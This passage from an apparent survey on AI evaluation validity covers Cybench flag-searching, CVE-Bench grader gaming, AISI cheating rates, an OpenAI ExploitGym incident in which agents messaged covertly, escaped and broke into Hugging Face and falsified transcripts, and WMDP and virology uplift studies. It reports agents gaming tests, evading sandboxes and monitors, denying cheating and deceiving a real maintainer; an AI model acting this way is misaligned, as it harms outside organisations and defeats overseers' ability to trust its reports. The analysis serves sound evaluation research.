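| Baseline, runs with cheating left out | 8 of 8 (100%) |
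| Standard, only clean passes count | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Severe, only clean passes count | 14 of 23 (61%) |

The 35% score is almost useless as a measure of Opus 4.8's hacking ability. Since the model solved everything it didn't cheat on, the score depended entirely on how often it searched for answers. A developer who used the score to argue that the model was too weak to be dangerous would have been badly wrong. The raw score of 83%, which included cheating, was much closer to what the model achieved under the standard instructions.

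Chance is unlikely to explain the rise from eight to 20. Each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions, but Kouremetis and colleagues estimated the random variation from pairs of runs without cheating. The outcome changed in 18.9% of those pairs, which implies that luck alone can move a model's total by about four challenges out of 23.

The drop from 20 to 14 under the severe instructions is also larger than that. This may be because those instructions forbid reading flag files directly, which is also the last step of some legitimate attacks. Strict rules can suppress real skill along with cheating, so the strictest instructions may not give the most accurate score.

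The "five times" figure comes from GPT-5.4, which passed ten challenges in the baseline runs, only two of them cleanly. It solved nine cleanly under the standard instructions and seven under the severe ones, so its raw score of ten was only slightly high. Claude Sonnet 5 passed nine in the baseline runs, three of them cleanly, and then solved ten cleanly under both of the stricter sets of instructions. Its baseline score was therefore about right, even though the solve rate implied that it was inflated threefold.

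Raw scores did overstate ability on average. For a fair comparison, it helps to leave Grok 4.20 out of the baseline too, since it has no valid runs under the standard instructions. The other 21 models have 483 runs under each:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All passes, baseline | 205 | 42.4% |
| Clean passes, baseline | 130 | 26.9% |
| Clean passes, standard | 174 | 36.0% |

If the clean passes under the standard instructions reflect the models' real ability, the raw score was about 6 points too high and the clean score about 9 points too low, so discarding the cheated passes made the estimate less accurate. The 36.0% is probably a little low, because the models still cheated in 90 of those runs and may have been able to solve some of the challenges properly.

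The clean solve rate understates what a model can do without cheating, because the model may have been able to solve some of the challenges it cheated on. Suppose a model could solve a share *q* of the challenges without cheating, but cheats on a share *c* of them, chosen at random. Its clean solve rate is then (1 − *c*) × *q*. If *c* is 33.0% and the clean solve rate is 26.1%, *q* is about 39%. That is somewhat higher than the 34% to 36% the models achieved when the instructions forbade cheating, as one would expect if models tend to search when they are stuck rather than at random.

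The clean score can also rank models in the wrong order. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 challenges in the baseline runs, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Opus 4.8 had eight, which makes GPT-5.5 look nearly twice as good. Under the standard instructions, Opus 4.8 solved 20 and GPT-5.5 solved 17, a difference that could be luck. Raw scores have the opposite bias because, as CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* notes, they penalize models that keep to the spirit of the task.

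Even the clean passes may overstate ability. A pass counted as clean if the audit found no sign that the model had looked things up. A model that remembered a solution from its training would not have needed to search for it, so its pass would have counted as clean.

Developers have mostly not published this kind of breakdown. Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four companies in their study that evaluate hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic had reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the test saturated. In Dreadnode's runs, Opus 4.6 passed 20 of the 23 challenges, 15 of them cleanly, and it solved 17 cleanly under the severe instructions. This is a strong result given that the model had one attempt of at most 30 minutes per challenge. Anthropic may well have been right about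 the model's ability, but readers couldn't confirm that from its report.

### Closing off the internet

Telling models not to cheat is easy, but some cheat anyway. Kouremetis and colleagues regard the instruction as a first step and would prefer to disable internet access, isolate the test environment and use unreleased challenges.

Disabling the internet also blocks legitimate uses, so a model might fail a challenge that it could easily solve in a real attack. In CAISI's transcripts, agents mostly used the internet to install software. They also consulted documentation and, for cryptography challenges, a public database of factored numbers. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows software installation and a short list of approved sites in its hacking tests. The Chinese company Zhipu reports a similar restriction in one of the evaluations on the page for its model *GLM-5.3*, where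 the agent can reach only essential sites for installing basic tools.

Restricting the connection does not stop a model from using what it remembers, as tests of the same model, GLM-5.3, showed in October 2026. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed instead of working out what is wrong. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined.

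"Contributed to" covers both runs in which the remembered code gave the model an early clue and runs in which it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The 80% is therefore not the share of successes that the model owed to memory. Irregular's instructions for that test didn't forbid using remembered code.

In a separate test, Irregular did forbid the model to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out remembered code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The disobedience is worrying, but it made the shortcut visible. A model that followed the rule literally could still have used the code it remembered without writing it down, and a reviewer would have had much less evidence of the shortcut. For this kind of test, using code that no model has seen is a better safeguard than a rule.

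### What an audit has to check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, set out four principles for reviewing transcripts.

An auditor should first decide what the audit is for. If the aim is to find out whether a model ever does something catastrophic, such as deleting a database, a few confirmed incidents are enough, and the main danger is missing one. If the aim is to correct a score, false alarms matter just as much as missed cases. Dreadnode used its audit to correct scores, so counting fruitless searches as cheating matters much more than it would in an audit for rare incidents.

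The auditor also needs the complete record, including everything the model was told. Without the instructions, nobody can tell whether a web search broke a rule. CAISI found that its reviewer models raised fewer false alarms after staff clarified the rules in the test instructions.

Next, people should check the labels on transcripts that weren't used to develop the rubric. Neither audit fully meets this standard. CAISI's staff checked the cases the system had flagged as successful cheating, which catches false alarms but not cheating the system missed. Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts to learn where their judge went wrong, but they did not independently test its accuracy beforehand, relying instead on an earlier study of a similar judge.

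The last principle is to compare the behavior with the outcome. Cheating that occurs almost entirely in failed runs can't have inflated a score by much. Kirgis and colleagues add that an auditor shouldn't claim that a behavior caused a success without running an experiment. Dreadnode's study is strongest on this point, because Dreadnode changed the instructions and ran Opus 4.8 again, which showed what the model would do if it didn't search. Sorting the baseline transcripts into clean and cheated could never have shown this.

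An audit should examine failures as well as successes, because faulty tasks can make scores too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which models act as airline customer-service agents and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they excluded those tasks, the average rate at which 13 models succeeded on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Faulty tasks in a hacking test could hide a dangerous ability in the same way.

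Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what a model will do elsewhere, and that a success is informative only if it would survive a small change in the conditions. A success that came from copying a flag found online would not. Some people object that only outcomes matter, and that a model shouldn't be penalized for looking up the answer when a real attacker wouldn't be. This objection is stronger when the target is a known flaw with a published attack, which a real attacker could also look up.

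A more practical objection is that language models are unreliable, so using them to audit other language models makes the audit unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues answer that spotting a particular behavior in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. That is plausible for short transcripts, but Dreadnode's averaged about 111 messages, and the researchers noticed that their judge tended to miss things in transcripts of more than 100. For example, it overlooked a search for flag files around step 200. They dealt with this by adding the pattern-matching program, which doesn't interpret the transcript but checks every message equally thoroughly.

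## Fooling the grader and leaving the test environment

Unlike a model that looks up a flag, a model that games the grader doesn't need to submit the right answer, only something that the scoring program accepts.

Scoring programs check whatever is easy to observe. To test whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a web server, an evaluator might have the program check whether the server has stopped responding. Exploiting the flaw stops the server, but there are other ways to stop it, and the program gives full marks for those too.

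CVE-Bench is a set of tasks in which an agent attacks web software through a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. The agent must cause a specific effect on a target server, such as creating a certain file, and a program checks the server for that effect. CAISI ran a non-public version with 15 tasks, and on several of them models caused the effect without using the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o each did this at least once. Often, several models found a loophole in the same task, which suggests that the tasks were at fault.

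In CAISI's published example, GPT-4o was supposed to write a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding. Flooding a server is one of the oldest and crudest attacks, so this pass is almost no evidence that GPT-4o could exploit a software flaw.

Some of the other cases may have been less trivial. A model that found a second flaw in the server, unknown to the evaluators, would also have avoided the intended flaw but shown more skill than the task required. An evaluator who marks every case where the model avoids the intended flaw as a failure could be discarding evidence of a dangerous ability.

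As on Cybench, most attempts failed. On CVE-Bench, several models edited the source code they had been given to study, apparently to weaken the real server, but the server was running a separate copy. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair bugs, some rewrote the tests used to grade their repairs, but the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. Even so, o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't fix the bug.

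### Task validity and outcome validity

The developers of CVE-Bench have since closed some of its loopholes. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent completes the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to require. Outcome validity means that the scoring program records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. GPT-4o's flood showed a lack of task validity. The program correctly recorded that the server had stopped, but an agent could stop it without exploiting the flaw.

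Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in three tasks where the agent had to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grading program checked only whether anything had contacted that server. They noticed that an agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept succeeding at one of the harder tasks. The agent had been contacting the server directly. In version 2.0, the server accepts traffic only from the web application, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

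The larger correction concerned outcome validity in nine tasks where the agent had to extract data from a database using an attack that makes the database pause. The grading program looked for a pause command in the database's log, but a command could appear there without running, so a failed attack could count as a success. Version 2.0 requires the agent to extract data from a particular column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

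The 32.5% may include more than cheating, because the old rule also passed an agent if its command ran but it got no data out. That agent had made real progress, but it now fails along with the agents whose attacks did nothing. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many of the lost passes were of each kind.

Some invalid passes don't involve gaming. Two of the original tasks counted a failed login as a success, and another let attackers open the administrator's page without a password. An agent could have passed these tasks while trying to do what the evaluators intended.

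### How often models try

AISI used a language model to look for attempts to cheat in its own hacking tests. It had not prompted any of the models to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
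| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. Like CAISI's figure for Cybench, all the rates are lower bounds.

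AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and Dreadnode had found the same on Cybench. AISI thinks the differences depend substantially on how each developer trained its models. That is plausible, though only a strong trend would show up in five models from two companies.

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target (sometimes including the machine they were running on), and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the answer. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly searched the web and attacked other systems, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their sandbox, the isolated computer environment in which a test runs. The cheating rate counts all of these equally, even though searching the web takes little skill and breaking out of a well-built sandbox may be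 harder than the test itself.

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was permitted, and may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

Models' written reasoning is not a reliable check either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes before each action, wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of cases. At other times, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. Visible reasoning can therefore help confirm that a model cheated, but reasoning with no sign of cheating doesn't rule it out, so the auditor has to look at the actions.

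AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results and knows of no case where a model cheated undetected. Most published scores receive less checking than this. Manual review still can't rule out cheating that the reviewers failed to recognize, and AISI expects its methods to become less effective as models improve.

In one case in AISI's analysis, staff had accidentally made a test impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt failed because AISI had secured those systems well.

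### The break-in at Hugging Face

Impossible tasks also contributed to a much more serious incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions. According to Willison (2026), it is meant to measure whether a model can turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack. The agent submits a flag, as in a capture-the-flag task.

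OpenAI wanted to measure the models' maximum ability, so it ran them without the safeguards used in its public products. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal package service. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

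The agents were supposed to work separately, but from July 8 they used the package service to leave one another messages. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unreported flaws in the service, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

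Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company didn't yet know whose system it was. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken in to get the test solutions. But according to the fuller accounts published in August, most of the agents already had the right answer.

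OpenAI had brought in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task without attacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check how an agent got the flag and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to defeat that check, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked.

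Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for around 60 of them, and solutions or records were the main motive for roughly 30. These counts are approximate because an AI model classified the reasoning and the investigators didn't have time to check its classifications carefully.

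The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI's own version of the grader looked only at the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

### What the incident did to the score

OpenAI's grader lacked task validity, since an agent could pass by submitting a flag it had worked out from the benchmark's public code. The grader described in the paper would have been better, because it also checked whether the agent had exploited the intended flaw.

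The resulting score could have been too high or too low. Agents that submitted a worked-out flag would have passed tasks they hadn't solved, including impossible ones. Others may have held back a flag that would have passed because they expected the scorer to reject it. Many agents stopped suddenly on July 12, probably because something outside the test shut them down, and they may never have submitted anything. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully investigate the agents' final submissions, so their findings can't be used to correct the score.

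Earlier ExploitGym scores may also be unreliable. OpenAI found that, before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. But Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's models had at some point given the correct flag for at least 70 of these tasks. The models might have found another flaw in the target, or they might have cheated. The estimate could also be too high. An evaluator should find out which explanation is right before using the old scores as a baseline.

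The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Besides lowering every model's score by the same amount, impossible tasks therefore give a persistent model a reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI had given some of these agents budgets large enough to keep looking for days.

The agents also tried to falsify their own transcripts to fool the scorer they thought would read them. Wijk and colleagues found false command outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, such as a command that printed a different word from the one it should have. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' finding, because OpenAI had supplied the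 transcripts containing the false outputs.

Either way, this is a problem for auditors, because reading transcripts is the main way to catch the other kinds of cheating, and it works only if the transcript accurately records what the model did. With models this good at hacking, evaluators also need to check that the transcript is accurate.

### A failed test and a dangerous ability

ExploitGym tests whether a model can build an attack from a reported flaw. While trying to pass the impossible tasks, the agents found unknown flaws in real systems, combined them with credentials that people had carelessly exposed online, and spread through a company's network. These abilities are the main concern in threat models for hacking, but ExploitGym awards no points for them, whether evaluators count a cheated run as a pass or a failure.

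OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice on June 27, when its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run. Agents in that run were already using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. An agent's attempt to cheat on a test can look like a problem with the test, even when it is also a security incident.

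Benchmark scores are doubtful because the evaluator built both the target and the scoring program, and may have left a loophole in either. Hugging Face's servers weren't built as a test, so the attack had no published solution, and no grader could be fooled into recording access the agents didn't have. Hugging Face had also detected the intrusion independently, before it knew a test was involved. OpenAI concluded that the hacking skills AISI had measured in simulated networks apply in the real world.

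The first of several objections to reading too much into this incident is that it took many agents. About 1,200 used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. The incident therefore doesn't show what someone could do with a single copy of the model, but it does show what a well-funded attacker might do, since such an attacker could also run many copies and could organize them better than these agents organized themselves.

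The research model's agents found the main route into Hugging Face, while a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced one of the attacks after other agents had developed it. Reproducing an attack takes skill, but much less than finding it, so the incident is strong evidence about the research model and weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the public could use.

OpenAI's safeguards are a less convincing reason for comfort. After the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and harness from its public product could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about what the models do by default, but it has little bearing on what they can do for someone who has bypassed the safeguards and asks them to attack a company.

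A break-in shows that a model has the ability, but the main limitation is that we can't infer a lack of ability when no break-in occurs. A model that stays in its sandbox might be worse at hacking, but it might also be better behaved, have been given a solvable task, or have run out of budget.

### Judging the shortcut by what it required

GPT-4o's flood and the Hugging Face attack were both shortcuts, and either could have earned a pass that was no evidence of ability at the intended task. But the Hugging Face attack took far more skill. Flooding an unprotected test server takes a single command, and many real websites have defenses against it. Few human teams could have done what the OpenAI agents did to systems that a technology company was actively defending.

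Leaving the test environment doesn't by itself show much skill. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking out.

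Anthropic says the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The consequences were still serious. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on. This behavior is alarming, but it is weak evidence of advanced hacking ability, because a moderately skilled person could have done the same. The strongest reason for concern is scale, since in another run a research model scanned about 9,000 targets without human help before it found one it could get into.

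A shortcut can also show what a model is willing to do more clearly than what it can do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in late July 2026 in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this wasn't an escape either. In some of the runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope, but it went out of scope in other runs too.

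In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, so the case doesn't show that Mythos 5 can carry out such an attack, but it does show that the model may try to deceive real people without being asked. The test scored only whether the agent could break into a simulated network, so it couldn't record this behavior.

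## Answer cues in biology tests and the gap between written and laboratory work

A model can pass a multiple-choice test without the knowledge the test is meant to measure, even with no server to attack and usually no internet to search, because the options often reveal the answer. Question writers tend to word the correct option carefully, with the qualifications it needs to be true, and then write three wrong ones quickly. The correct option is therefore often the longest, and students have long known to pick the longest answer when in doubt.

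This matters for biology because much of the public evidence on biological risk comes from written questions.

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a widely used set of 1,273 four-option questions released in March 2024. Blind guessing should get about 25%. The questions cover facts that are related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves, on the assumption that a model that can answer them probably has the dangerous knowledge too. Researchers use WMDP-Bio to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to check whether a method for removing that knowledge has worked.

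### Picking the longest answer

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, noticed that the longest option was correct in 42% of the questions. Options like "all of the above" were also usually correct. A program that always picked the longest option would score 42% without knowing any biology. Gemma 2B, a small Google model they studied, scored 44.0%.

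Gemma may not have been choosing by length, and Farrell and colleagues tried to find the questions it really could answer. They put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model got right every time. When they then showed it the options without the question, it still chose correctly in all 24 orders for 39 of the 172. Shuffling the options can reveal that a model favours the letter B, but not that it favours the longest option.

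In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that always picking the longest option scores 46%. The two teams may have measured length or handled ties differently. They also gave three larger models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%, all at least twice the score expected from guessing. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends three months before WMDP-Bio came out.

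All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly (31.8% of the test). If their correct answers had been independent, they would have overlapped on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably responding to the same cues. O'Brien and colleagues classed those 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

The robust subset still contains some cues. Based on calculations from the published percentages, the three models got between 27% and 34% of its 868 items right without seeing the questions. A model that wasn't used to build the subset would probably score slightly higher, because O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that these three models had got right, including by lucky guesses.

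Some of the 405 questions may still test knowledge. A virologist who saw only the four options could often rule out one or two because they are false regardless of the question. Correct answers given without seeing the question therefore reflect both test-taking tricks and knowledge of biology, in unknown proportions.

### Claims about removed knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a better test because they were trying to keep models from learning about dangerous biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to the subject. They used a weak filter and a strong one, which removed more documents.

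| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the robust subset, the filtered models score 34% or 35%, about the same as the much larger Llama 3.3 scored there without being shown the questions, so these scores are hardly evidence of any knowledge. Their scores on the whole test are about 40%, well above 25%, which taken alone could suggest that the filter left a good deal of hazardous knowledge in place.

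The strong filter also looks slightly better than the weak one on the whole test, but only because of the shortcut questions. On the robust questions, the weak filter is ahead by less than a point, which is well within chance.

Filtering also lowered scores on the shortcut questions, by 17 to 24 points. This is odd if the unfiltered model was answering them by length, since picking the longest option doesn't require having trained on biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice at multiple-choice questions, and both gained only about two points on the robust subset, which suggests that the drop wasn't due to filtered models being less used to the format. Some of the 405 questions probably draw on biology, so an evaluator who discards them all loses some information.

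The better a model guesses, the more its score overstates its knowledge. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate *g*, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which gives *k* = (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). The unfiltered model's score of 52.8% implies that it knew 37% of the answers if its guesses succeeded 25% of the time, but only 13% if it picked the longest option whenever it was unsure. The true share is probably in between, because there is no evidence that the model followed the length rule consistently.

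Multiple-choice scores can also make a method for removing knowledge from a model look more effective than it is. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, for example, greatly lowered Gemma 2B's score on WMDP-Bio. Farrell and colleagues noticed that the altered model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. A model that always picks the same letter will score close to chance, however much knowledge it retains.

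O'Brien and colleagues added false biology to the training data of their filtered models, expecting scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach a model correct facts. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit answer cues in the tests.

Hiding the options avoids much of this. For 1,076 of the questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as its choice. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance, which is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was gone. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text, did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice but slightly worse when the options were hidden.

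A developer who claims a model no longer has hazardous knowledge should therefore test it in more than one format. Even then, the claim covers only what the model remembers. The filtered models did well on a separate set of questions when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

A model can also know the answers and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known case. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology laboratory work, and they are hard to guess. For each question, the test-taker must select all the correct statements, and no others, from a list of four to ten. Random marking would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

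OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1%, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of them.

The answers don't seem easy to look up either, since novices with an internet connection later scored only 5.1%. So o3 probably knew more about troubleshooting, at least on paper, than most of the virologists. But many biosecurity experts worry about a novice using a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and the test doesn't show that this is possible. In February 2026, two groups published studies that measured how much better novices did when they worked with models.

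### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant work. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

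The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

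The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Most of the other measures favoured the models. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded and 55.3% of the others did (P = 0.059). They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.)

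Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in its summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect".

### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result in a study with no laboratory work. Their participants answered questions and wrote code for eight sets of biology tasks, and could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, either with models or without.

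Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for the experts in this study. They also scored higher than the experts on a test about human pathogens, 41.3% to 31.0%, but lower on one about molecular biology.

The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference. The estimate also depends heavily on the ten people who did all the written tests, and they may not be typical.

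Solution contamination is evidently a problem with human test-takers too, as some participants found questions from two of the tests posted online in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one of these tests. For the other, they asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply, since most were paid hourly and had nothing to gain by cheating.

### Why the results differ

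The choice of models can't explain much of the difference, because both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The use of an odds ratio explains a little of the gap. If accuracy starts at 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 raises it to about 18%, which is 3.6 times as many correct answers. Converting the ends of the interval gives a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was 1.42 times, with an interval reaching 2.62. The two ranges overlap slightly, but not enough to say that the studies agree.

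A more important reason is that a novice can hand in the model's answer on a written test, but not in a laboratory task that requires a dish of living cells. About 80% of the participants with models in the computer study reported getting direct answers to key questions, and the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Much of the novices' gain may simply come from passing on the model's answers, with some correct answers lost along the way.

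Zhang and colleagues found no gain from models on one of the eight sets of tasks, where novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start of that set, which the researchers think turned a search for information into a reading exercise. This is weak evidence, because a section of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help, but it fits the idea that models mostly helped people find information.

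Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, and a well-written question already contains much of the expertise. Novices in a laboratory have to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if the hard part was seeing how to do something.

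*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an earlier pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also argues that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. Such skill, learned by practice and hard to put into words, is called tacit knowledge.

However, tacit knowledge was only part of the problem in the 2025 trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to re-examine a step in one of the core tasks that needs no manual skill, only the choice of the right materials and method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having asked for the right materials, but many had asked for several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted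 only 29 who began their last attempt with a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

That changes the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The 41% may overestimate the rate for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly were probably more capable. Still, the models had often given bad advice on a question they could in principle have answered from text alone. The high benchmark scores had therefore overstated both how well models could advise a novice in writing and how much the novice could do with that advice.

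Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing estimates from such different studies. They would like future studies to separately measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. That seems right, because a single figure for uplift doesn't show which of these steps the model has made easier.

### What the laboratory trial leaves open

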